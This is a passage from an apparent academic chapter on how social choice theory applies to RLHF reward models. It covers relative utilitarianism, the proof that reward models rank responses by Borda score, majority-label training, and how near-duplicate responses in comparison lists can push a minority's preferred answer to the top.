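Subtracting the minimum in the formula shifts every alternative's total by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. The division can, because it gives each person a weight of one over the gap between their best and worst alternatives in $B$. This sets the weights that Harsanyi left unspecified, but makes them depend on $B$.

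Suppose we add a fourth response, which advises breaking into the landlord's house. Dev thinks this is no worse than withholding rent, but for Ella the drop from withholding rent to breaking in is nine times the drop from the reminder to withholding rent.

| Response | Dev, either set | Ella, three responses | Total | Ella, four responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.90 |
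| Letter | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| Withhold rent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Break in | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The letter now beats the reminder, although neither Dev nor Ella has changed their mind about either. Ella's range is ten times as wide as before, so her preferences among the other outputs count for a tenth of what they did. In the same way, anyone who loathes one output in the set loses influence over the choice among the rest.

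Sprumont's 2018 article gives an example in which one person's best possible outcome changes. One patient has disease A and another has disease B, and research might produce no treatment, a good one or an excellent one for either disease. These outcomes give the patient with that disease a utility of 0, ½ or 1. A good treatment for A alone then ties with a good treatment for B alone. If scientists discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome and counts as 1, so society now prefers the good treatment for B. To choose between two good treatments, society therefore has to know whether an excellent one could exist. Sprumont doesn't consider this necessarily immoral but thinks it may be hard to apply in practice.

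Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace the objection about added options to Arrow in 1951. Other critics of the 0–1 scale say that best and worst outcomes don't mean the same to everybody. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of gambles over one dollar, where the scale treats winning the dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one. The scale's defenders reply that it is fair to treat everyone's best outcomes as equal in a collective decision, and everyone's worst outcomes as equal, without claiming that people feel the same about them.

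Karni and Weymark turned this reply into a proof. They require the collective to be indifferent between $p$ and $q$ when one person prefers $p$ to $q$, another prefers $q$ to $p$ exactly as strongly on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions and the condition that makes his weights unique, this requirement implies that all the weights are equal. If they weren't, the collective would share the preference of whichever of the two had more weight. The proof is persuasive only to the extent that the 0–1 scale is a good measure of strength, and the strengths it gives depend on which outputs are available. In the table, Ella's preference for the reminder over the letter has a strength of 0.9 in one set and 0.09 in the other.

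### Other rules and other scales

Some economists kept the 0–1 scale but did not add up the utilities. Relative utilitarianism has an awkward feature when two people have exactly opposite preferences over two alternatives, because it ranks a coin toss no higher than giving one of them their way. Sprumont's relative egalitarianism, from his 2012 article, ranks alternatives by the lowest normalised utility anyone receives, breaking ties by the next lowest, and so on. It ranks the coin toss higher because the toss gives both people ½, while either alternative gives one person 1 and the other 0.

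In a 2018 article, Sprumont set each person's utility for their worst outcome to 0 and multiplied the utilities across people. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the method doesn't require knowing each person's best outcome. But an outcome scores 0 if it is anyone's worst, however much everyone else likes it, and in a large population most responses could be someone's worst.

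Neither rule prevents the break-in from changing the choice. On the three-response set, the lowest utility and the product are both 0.9 for the reminder and 0.1 for the letter. Adding the break-in raises both of the letter's values to 0.91 and leaves the reminder's at 0.9, so both rules switch to the letter, as relative utilitarianism does.

A different scale does slightly better here. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord study how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, so they have to compare theories much as economists compare people. To give the theories an equal say, they propose equalising the variance of each theory's values instead of the range. Variance measures how spread out the values are across all the options, so it depends less on the two extremes. For Dev and Ella, variance normalisation agrees with the 0–1 scale on the original three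 responses. After the break-in is added, Dev's weight is about 8.6 times Ella's. The letter needs a ratio above 9 to win, so the reminder narrowly stays ahead.

But variance depends on how many options of each kind there are. Suppose the set contains 50 almost identical reminders, 50 almost identical letters and one piece of advice to withhold rent. On the 0–1 scale, Dev and Ella still have equal weight. With variance normalisation, Dev's weight rises to about 4.2 times Ella's, because nearly all the options are now reminders or letters, and he has little preference between them. Giving each group of copies the weight of a single option would avoid this, but it requires deciding what counts as a copy. For a language model, which can word the same advice in many ways, this seems at least as hard as choosing the extremes.

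Fleurbaey and Zuber set the level and slope of everyone's utility equal at the poverty line, rather than using the extremes. If people dislike risk, anyone below the line then takes priority over anyone above it. This suits the distribution of income, where there may be no best outcome, but it is hard to think of an equivalent of the poverty line for answers about a boiler.

### When people also disagree about the facts

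The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People often disagree about what a response would lead to as well as what they want, and Harsanyi's assumptions then conflict. Brandl recounts the economist Philippe Mongin's result that if the individuals and the collective all maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the collective can generally respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one person's preferences.

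Mongin doubted that all unanimous preferences deserve respect. Brandl gives an example whose numbers fit the boiler case. Suppose a formal letter will end with the tenant either staying in a repaired flat or moving out. Fay wants the tenant to stay, Gus wants the tenant to move out, and each thinks their preferred outcome is 90 per cent likely. Each assigns a utility of 1 to that outcome and 0 to the other, so the letter has an expected utility of 0.9 for both. The reminder will certainly produce a temporary heater, which Fay values at 0.9 and Gus at 0.8. Fay is therefore indifferent and Gus prefers the letter. These preferences support the letter less than they seem to, because Fay and Gus like it for incompatible reasons and at least one of them is badly wrong about the landlord.

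Brandl's rule averages people's probabilities and adds their 0–1 utilities. Here the average makes the two outcomes equally likely, so the letter scores 1 in total and the reminder scores 1.7. The rule therefore selects the reminder. If they accepted the averaged probabilities, both people would also prefer the reminder. Brandl proves that this is the only rule that meets six conditions, including a version of independence of redundant alternatives.

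Sprumont (2019) instead kept unanimity and let the collective depart from expected utility. His rule again adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1, each calculated with the person's own probabilities, and would choose the letter by 1.8 to 1.7. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, extended his framework with a family of rules between adding utilities and protecting the worst-off person. The planner picks a range of weights for the individuals and scores each option by its lowest weighted sum of utilities within that range. The rule is relative utilitarianism if the range contains only equal weights, and it considers only the lowest individual utility if the range contains all possible weights.

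### Who picks the reference set

In Sprumont's 2019 framework, the set of relevant outcomes is part of the problem given to the rule. Peitler and Schlag object that his conditions don't determine which outcomes are relevant, so a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing a set that supports it. In the table above, for example, somebody at the company who wanted the assistant to send the letter could insist on including advice to break in because it is a possible response.

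This kind of steering has limits. Under independence of inessential expansions, an added alternative changes nothing unless it becomes somebody's new best or worst. Sprumont's 2018 article also describes the planner as committing to a rule before people report their preferences. If the planner had to commit to the set of alternatives at the same time, tailoring the set to those reports would be harder, though still possible, because anyone could guess that some people would be horrified by a break-in.

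A more substantial reply is that some sets are better justified than others. In his 2012 article, Sprumont interprets Dhillon and Mertens's set as the alternatives that are both feasible and "just". He uses "just" in the weak sense of ethically acceptable, and says "lawful" would approximate it. He calls defining the set a fundamental ethical issue. He also argues that the collective ranking should be able to change with the set, for the same reason the compromise-seekers give in the boiler example.

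A lawfulness test would exclude the break-in and put the reminder back in the lead, by 1.9 to 1.1. But in a country that also forbids withholding rent, only the reminder and the letter would remain, and they would tie because Dev and Ella would each give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other. Peitler and Schlag's own remedy is to derive the set of responses from the decision itself, using either the current menu or the whole setting. The menu leaves the planner less to choose, but if the setting is used, somebody still has to decide which responses belong to it.

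## 2023: Reward models trained on pooled comparisons rank by Borda score

Reward models learn from comparisons rather than from utilities like Dev's and Ella's, so developers never have to choose a common scale for different people's preferences, but training still sets one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained in the usual way on many people's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another response drawn at random from the comparison pool. A response that no user can receive may therefore affect which of two others ranks higher, if annotators saw it during training.

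### Deriving the result

The proof assumes ideal conditions. The developers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt, and training can give each response whatever score fits best, independently of the others. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of drawing response $z$ from the comparison pool, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. A tie counts as one half, as does comparing a response with itself. If the developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the pool, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

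$$L(r) = -\sum_{y}\sum_{z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Raising the score of $y$ a little reduces the loss on comparisons that $y$ wins, at a rate of $1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. It increases the loss on comparisons that $y$ loses, at a rate of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Adding these effects up gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = q(y)\sum_{z} q(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

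At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response in the pool, so

$$\underbrace{\sum_{z} q(z)\,P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of } y} = \sum_{z} q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the share of comparisons against the pool that the fitted model predicts $y$ will win. Training makes this predicted share equal to the actual share for every response, even if no set of scores could fit every pair.

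The right-hand side also has the form $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Since $f$ increases with $t$, the response with the higher Borda score also has the higher learned score. Halpern and colleagues gave this version of the proof, with an explicit comparison pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that every pair was equally likely.

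The proof does not require the Bradley–Terry model to describe people correctly, although the chapter lists this as a condition. *Aggregation* has a similar theorem for direct preference optimisation, which tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The proof assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same pool. If developers show some pairs more often than independent draws would, each response is compared with a different mix of responses, $f$ is no longer the same for all of them, and the order can change. The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always reduces the loss, so there is no best finite score. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, and prove that this preserves the Borda order when all pairs are equally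 likely. In an uneven pool, the same penalty would pull the scores of rarely shown responses harder towards zero, which could alter the order.

Real reward models also break the assumption of independent scores, because they compute every score from the same parameters.

### An old result about chess

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with introducing the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, long before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. He applied it to the 1924 New York chess tournament, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026).

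If all players meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by their win-loss records, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a familiar result. Each annotator's ranking can be treated as a tournament between responses, and a response's Borda score is its record across all the annotators' tournaments. Halpern and colleagues report that Zermelo and several later authors assumed the model correctly described the players. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, came closest to the general version of the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and worked out its implications when the comparisons come from people who disagree.

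### Five annotators and a changing pool

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red (R) first, green (G) second and blue (B) third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

A colour gets 1 point each time a person prefers it to another colour. Red gets 7 points, 5 against green and 2 against blue. Blue gets 6, 3 against each of the others, and green gets 2. If all pairs are equally common, a reward model will therefore score red highest. But three of the five people prefer blue to red, and three prefer blue to green. This makes blue the *Condorcet winner*, the alternative that beats each of the others in a majority vote.

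Solving the equations for this example puts red's score about 0.31 above blue's and 1.55 above green's. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do, and that 82 per cent prefer red to green, when everyone does. The two errors cancel out, so red's average win rate against the other colours is 70 per cent in both the model and the data.

Now suppose green makes up a share $g$ of the comparison pool. Against green, red wins every time and blue wins 60 per cent of the time, which gives red an advantage of 0.4. Against either of the other colours, blue has an advantage of 0.1. (If the opponent is red, for instance, blue wins 60 per cent and red ties with itself at 50.) The difference between their Borda scores is therefore

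$$\text{Borda}(R) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.4\,g - 0.1\,(1-g) = 0.5\,g - 0.1.$$

Red outranks blue exactly when green makes up more than a fifth of the pool, however the rest is split between red and blue. With equal shares of all three, red leads by about 0.07. If green's share falls to a tenth, blue leads by 0.05, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

A similar formula covers any two responses $x$ and $y$ if everyone has a strict ranking:

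$$\text{Borda}(x) - \text{Borda}(y) = \big(q(x)+q(y)\big)\Big(P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12\Big) + \sum_{z \neq x,y} q(z)\Big[P(x \succ z \succ y) - P(y \succ z \succ x)\Big].$$

The first term is the direct majority between the two responses, weighted by their combined share of the pool, $q(x)+q(y)$. The second counts people who rank some other response between them. In a pool of thousands of different responses, $q(x)+q(y)$ is tiny, so someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ but ranks nothing in the pool between them has almost no influence on which ranks higher.

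Green's strong influence is odd, since all five people like it less than red. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) calls Borda's rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to including such unanimously worse alternatives, and criticizes its sensitivity to near-duplicates too. Nehring proposes letting the weights on comparison alternatives depend on people's preferences instead of making them all equal.

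### Broad and narrow Borda rules

Suppose a company trains a reward model on equal shares of the three colours and then bans green. The scores don't change, so red still outranks blue. If the company trains a new model using only comparisons of red with blue, blue scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

Sen distinguished the "broad" Borda rule, which counts points over the whole setting, from the "narrow" rule, which counts them only over the current menu. These are the two ways of handling the seven people's rankings after the ban on advice to withhold rent.

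| | Broad: train once on all three | Narrow: retrain on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Green allowed | Red above blue | Red above blue |
| Green banned | Red above blue | Blue above red |
| Green banned, and red's two supporters rank it last | Blue above red | Blue above red |
| Menu independence | Holds | Fails |
| Arrow's IIA | Fails | Holds |

In the third row, red's two supporters rank the colours red, blue, green. Blue then gets 8 points and red gets 7 when all three colours are counted, so the broad rule violates Arrow's IIA. The narrow rule violates menu independence, as recounting did in the boiler example.

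Arrow's club, which recounted its points after removing a candidate, was using the narrow rule. Salles notes that Arrow knew the procedure as the rank-order method and had probably never heard of Borda.

Developers who train a reward model and then add filters are using the broad rule, except that the points come from the comparison pool instead of the whole setting, so a possible response that no annotator saw has no influence. The narrow rule would require a new reward model for every menu, which is impractical when best-of-N sampling produces a different menu for each question.

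The broad rule also makes it safe to exaggerate. Blue's three supporters could claim to prefer green to red. Red would then fall to 4 points, with green on 5 and blue on 6, so the model would score blue highest. If the supporters know that the company has banned green, they don't risk getting it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever a model aggregates by Borda score.

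### What the score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what standard they apply, or a passing mood.

They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people. Its percentile for one person is the share of the pool that the person likes less, counting ties as half. This puts people's preferences on a common scale, of the kind economists had debated since Harsanyi. Relative utilitarianism keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's utilities, while the Borda score replaces each gap with the share of the pool that falls inside it. When the pool is the original three responses to the tenant in equal shares, relative utilitarianism scores the reminder 1.9 and the letter 1.1, but their Borda scores tie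 because neither Dev nor Ella ranks anything between the two.

This scale can work against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the customers who supply comparisons have high incomes and slightly prefer to read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. But information about the grants matters enormously to a few users. Adding up utilities would favour including the information, but its Borda score is low. The researchers point out that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

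Borda order can also differ from the order of average utilities even when every majority agrees with the averages. In the paper's example, response A has utility 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has utility 3 for 90 per cent of people and 1 for the rest, and C has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority of 60 per cent prefers A to both B and C. But 90 per cent prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda score to 0.60, above A's 0.57.

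A better training method could not always recover average utilities from comparisons, because a mild preference and a strong one look the same, as when Dev and Ella chose between only the reminder and the letter. Comparisons give the same order as average utilities if the hidden context acts like random noise of equal size for every response, but this seems unlikely for a topic on which people have lasting disagreements.

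The researchers tested the theorem on an artificial problem in which the alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. An alternative $a$ below 0.8 had utility $a$. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either $2a$ or 0, depending on a coin toss that was not part of the reward model's input. Average utility is therefore $a$ throughout and is highest at 1. The learned scores stayed close to the Borda scores, which rise to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drop to 0.45 at the threshold. Alternative 1 has the same Borda score as alternative 0.45, even though its average utility is the highest.

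They then trained reward models on real text, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had compared some pairs of responses in the dataset by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first the models could infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

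| Training labels and scoring method | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the method named in the paper's title. The model outputs a probability distribution over possible scores for each response, which is wide if the labels conflict. Ranking responses by a value near the bottom of this distribution roughly halved the ordinary model's failure rate on jailbreaks and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. This aggregation rule is different from Borda, and under it a bad result on any one standard comes close to vetoing a response.

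This experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than the artificial one. Almost any way of averaging two sets of labels would give a failure rate between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent, and the relabelling created much of the conflict. The experiment does show that a single score can hide a disagreement that another method can detect from the same comparisons.

### Maskin's defence

The economist Eric Maskin thinks opinions of a third alternative should count in this way. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that binary IIA is stricter than it needs to be. His main example has the same structure as the colour example. In it, 45 per cent of voters rank $x$ first, $z$ second and $y$ third, while 55 per cent rank $y$ first, $x$ second and $z$ third. Borda's rule puts $x$ first, but if the smaller group moves $z$ to last place, $y$ wins. Maskin considers this reasonable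 because a voter who puts $z$ between $x$ and $y$ probably sees a larger difference between $x$ and $y$ than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

He proves that inference by assuming that a spectator knows how someone ranks three alternatives but not their utilities, and has no prior reason to expect any one alternative to have a higher utility than another. If $z$ ranks between $x$ and $y$, the utility gap between $x$ and $y$ is the whole distance from the person's best alternative to the worst. Otherwise $x$ and $y$ are next to each other in the ranking, and the gap is only part of that distance. On average, then, the gap is larger when $z$ is in the middle.

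Maskin's *modified* IIA lets the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depend only on how each person ranks the two and how many alternatives each person ranks between them. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only rule that meets this condition along with several milder ones. The milder conditions require the rule to work for all profiles, treat people alike, treat alternatives alike, respond to added support and avoid sudden jumps. They also require that if separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative comes first for the groups combined.

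The modified condition alone doesn't single out Borda's rule. Gendler (2024) studies other rules that satisfy it in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, and Maskin describes one of Gendler's rules that fails only the requirement about combining groups.

The defence applies awkwardly to reward models because Maskin's theorem requires a rule to treat all alternatives alike, whereas a reward model weights each one by its share of the comparison pool. Cutting green's share from a third to a tenth reverses the order of red and blue, and Maskin's argument gives no basis for choosing between those shares. The theorem supports at most a reward model trained on a pool in which all the alternatives are equally common.

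His assumption about the spectator is also harder to accept here. He justifies it by imagining that society chooses its rule before knowing the alternatives, but developers usually know a good deal about what is in the pool, since they chose the models that wrote it. If green were a near-duplicate of red, finding it between red and blue would be little evidence of how strongly anyone felt. The inference also holds only on average. On the 0–1 scale, Ella prefers the reminder to the letter nine times as strongly as Dev prefers the letter to the reminder, but their rankings don't show this.

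Maskin also argues that his condition still prevents spoilers, such as a minor candidate who takes first-place votes from a more popular one. But he keeps the list of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who doesn't run as ranked last by every voter. If green withdraws in this sense, red's two supporters rank green below blue, and blue wins. Green isn't a spoiler by Maskin's definition, because nobody ranked it first, but for a company deciding whether to block a response, the withdrawal still changes the result.

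Supporters of Borda's rule and of majority rule have been arguing since the eighteenth century. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* argues for majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, whose defence of Borda it describes as arguably the most systematic so far. For chatbots, Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda's rule favours widely acceptable responses and marks down polarising ones, which its critics say rewards blandness. In the colour example, blue is the polarising choice, with three first places and two last.

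### One label per pair, or one majority label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it can rank a majority's favourite second. They answer that developers seldom collect the percentages that appear in the Borda theorem, because most pairs get only one label. They therefore assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, possibly from a different person each time.

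Each $P(y \succ z)$ is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beat. This is Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of majority contests they win, so a response that beats all the others always comes first. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking of the responses, the reward model reproduces that ranking. The Borda theorem still holds, because Borda and Copeland give the same ranking when every $P(y \succ z)$ is 0 or 1.

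In this result, however, the majority on each pair is a single person's answer. Suppose the developers ask one random person about each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60 per cent chance of beating each of the others. Blue wins both of its comparisons and comes first 36 per cent of the time. Red beats blue, and so comes first, 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. Red therefore comes first more often than blue, even though most people prefer blue to each of the other colours.

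If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as on the InstructGPT project, the labels follow that person's ranking. For that prompt, the annotator is a dictator in Arrow's sense, although one chosen by chance.

Real reward models also learn from many similar prompts. Thousands of tenants may ask about broken boilers, and different annotators will judge similar sets of replies. A model that gives similar replies similar scores has to fit the percentage of annotators who prefer one kind of reply to another, even though each pair has only one label. This probably moves its ranking back towards Borda order. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of labelling.

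If the labels are all 0 or 1 and agree with a single ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so there is no finite best fit. The order of the responses is clear, but the size of the gaps depends on when training stops or on any penalty for large scores. Those gaps affect how often the tuned language model gives each response.

Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with a single label for the majority's choice. They prove that training on these labels implements Copeland's rule for the whole group if every annotator has a complete ranking. A response that everyone prefers to another then always ranks above it, and a Condorcet winner always comes first. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, and blue stays ahead of red whatever green's share of the pool. Halpern and colleagues say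 that many prominent projects already reduce their labels to majority votes, so these projects have switched rules, possibly without intending to.

Majority labels ignore the size of each majority, so 51 per cent counts as much as 99. They also don't restore Arrow's IIA. Among the seven people with views on the boiler, four prefer the reminder to the letter, five prefer the letter to withholding rent, and five prefer withholding rent to the reminder. These majorities form a circle in which each response wins one contest, so all three tie. Suppose the three people who rank withholding rent second move it to last place. The reminder then wins two contests and the letter one, so the reminder ranks above the letter, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. Circles may be common in long lists of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three annotators, the probability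 of a circle somewhere in the list approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

Another way to reduce the pool's influence is to stop fitting scores. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, search for the ranking that agrees with as many of the individual judgements as possible. They prove that this ranking approaches the correct one even if some items appear more often than others. But their proof assumes there is a correct ranking that every rater is more likely than not to follow on any given pair. The five people ranking colours don't meet that condition, since two would always choose red over blue and three would always choose blue.

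## 2023 to 2025: Longer lists and near-duplicate responses

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare two responses at a time, but some developers collect choices from longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) mentions language models that suggest several replies to a customer service worker, whose choice can then serve as training data. If the list contains several versions of the same answer, fitting scores to such choices in the usual way can give the highest score to a response that only a minority favours. Near-duplicates can also change what a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, though for a different reason.

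### Dogs, cats and felines

Xu and colleagues imagine a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of its users love dogs and half love cats, so if the possible answers are "dog" and "cat", each is the favourite of 50 per cent. If "feline" is added to the list, dog lovers still choose "dog". Cat lovers don't care which word the chatbot uses, so half of them choose "cat" and half choose "feline". The shares are now 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Nobody's feelings about pets have changed, but "dog" has gone from being as popular as "cat" to twice as popular, which breaks Luce's condition.

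Developers who train on lists usually extend the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the probability of choosing response $y$ from a list $Y$ is

$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}.$$

For a list of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For longer lists it satisfies Luce's condition, because the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of a third. Adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" therefore lowers the predicted share of people who choose "dog" from a half to a third, even though "feline" is just another word for a cat. Transport economists call this the red bus / blue bus problem, because such a model predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus if half the buses are painted a new colour.

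### How a minority's response comes out on top

A wrong prediction about shares would matter less if the order of the scores were still right, but it may not be. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators want the assistant to send the tenant's landlord a reminder, and 40 per cent want it to send the formal letter. The list they see contains two versions of the reminder, equally good in everyone's eyes, and one letter. The reminder's supporters split evenly, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training looks for scores that reproduce these shares, which requires

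$$\frac{e^{r(\text{letter})}}{e^{r(\text{reminder})}} = \frac{0.4}{0.3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(\text{letter}) - r(\text{reminder}) = \ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.29.$$

The reward model scores the minority's response higher. If the list had only one version of the reminder, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the reminder would lead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Adding the second version halves the first one's share, which lowers its score relative to the minority's response by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

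Tuning can then magnify the mistake. If the starting language model was equally likely to send a reminder or a letter, at $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model sends the letter about 18 times as often as the reminder.

Xu and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. Suppose there are two kinds of response, and a share $p$ of people always choose one of the first kind if the list has any, picking at random among them. Everyone else does the same with the second kind. Each list has $n$ responses, drawn independently from a language model that produces the first kind with probability $\zeta$. With enough data, the reward model scores the second kind higher if

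$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}.$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of the first kind in lists that contain both kinds. Lists with only one kind are left out because choices from them don't show which kind people prefer. If the two kinds had equal scores, the formula for lists would predict that people choose the first kind a fraction $F(\zeta)$ of the time. When people choose it less often than that, training lowers its score.

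For four responses and $\zeta = 0.8$,

$$F(0.8) = \frac{0.8 - 0.4096}{1 - 0.4096 - 0.0016} \approx 0.66,$$

so a response that 65 per cent of people prefer gets the lower score. The threshold is 0.60 for lists of three and about 0.78 for lists of ten, and it approaches 0.8 as the lists get longer. The odd consequence is that a starting model that mostly produces what the majority wants makes it harder for the majority to win.

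In the version of tuning that Xu and colleagues analyse, the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters less and less as data accumulate, so the tuned model ends up giving almost only the second kind of response. They proved that the same happens under direct preference optimisation. They also simulated a population in which 60 per cent preferred the first kind, with $\zeta = 0.8$. The language model learned to give the majority's kind of response when trained on pairs, but the minority's when trained on longer lists.

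### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues then tested real language models on a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected 200 answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to say no in one short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add something about who Oppenheimer was. They used half of the answers for training and half for testing.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. The researchers told it to imagine wanting a concise answer for 30 per cent of the choices, and wanting to learn more about the question for the rest. One training set had 800 pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 lists of four answers, each with one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both sets.

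The researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, and averaged the results over three runs. They tested both reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The one trained on pairs matched the annotators' preferences about 70 per cent of the time, the same as if it had always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The one trained on lists of four matched them less than half the time, because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

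This result is expected, because if 70 per cent of the choices are split evenly among three similar answers, each gets about 23 per cent, while the lone short answer gets 30 per cent. GPT-4's answers would together have needed more than 75 per cent of the choices for each to beat the short one.

The experiment shows that this problem can occur, but does not measure how often. Xu and colleagues chose the three-to-one lists and the two types of annotator to bring the problem out. They report that other prompts gave similar results, but present only this one. Human annotators who want a fuller answer may also care which of the three they get.

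### Why pairs avoid most of this

With two responses per query, votes cannot split. The threshold $F(\zeta)$ is then one half for every $\zeta$, so the response that most people prefer always gets the higher score. Ordinary pairwise training therefore largely avoids the failure. The InstructGPT project also largely avoided it, because it converted full rankings into pairs, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common.

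Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could also turn a single choice from a list into several pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. In the reminder example, it doesn't help if developers record only that the chosen response beats each of the others. Of every 100 annotators, 40 choose the letter, 30 choose the first reminder, and 30 choose the second reminder. The last group's choices provide no comparison between the letter and the first reminder, so the letter wins 40 of the 70 recorded comparisons between those two. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the letter the same lead as before, $\ln(4/3)$. The conversion corrects the order only if annotators also rank the responses they didn't choose.

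Some training methods fail even on pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to make a language model reflect the range of opinion in a population, so a 60–40 split should lead to a 60–40 mix of responses. It has no separate reward model and treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. If people prefer the first kind of response to the second 60 to 40, training makes each individual response of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each one of the second kind. With 10 possible responses of the first kind and $m$ of the second, the first kind's total probability is

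$$\frac{15}{15 + m}.$$

This gives the intended 60 per cent if $m$ is 10, but only 13 per cent if $m$ is 100. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for *sequence likelihood calibration*, another method that works on the probabilities of whole responses. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one. In the boiler example, the formal letter would gain relative to the reminder simply because it is longer.

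### Copies in the comparison pool

Standard reward models trained on pairs rank responses by Borda score. They don't split votes between near-duplicates, but each near-duplicate adds another opponent to the comparison pool. The colour example illustrates the effect. Two of its five annotators rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. In each comparison, an annotator gives one point to the colour they prefer, or half a point each to a colour and its own copy.

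| Pool, with all items equally common | Red's points | Blue's points | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each colour | 7 | 6 | Red |
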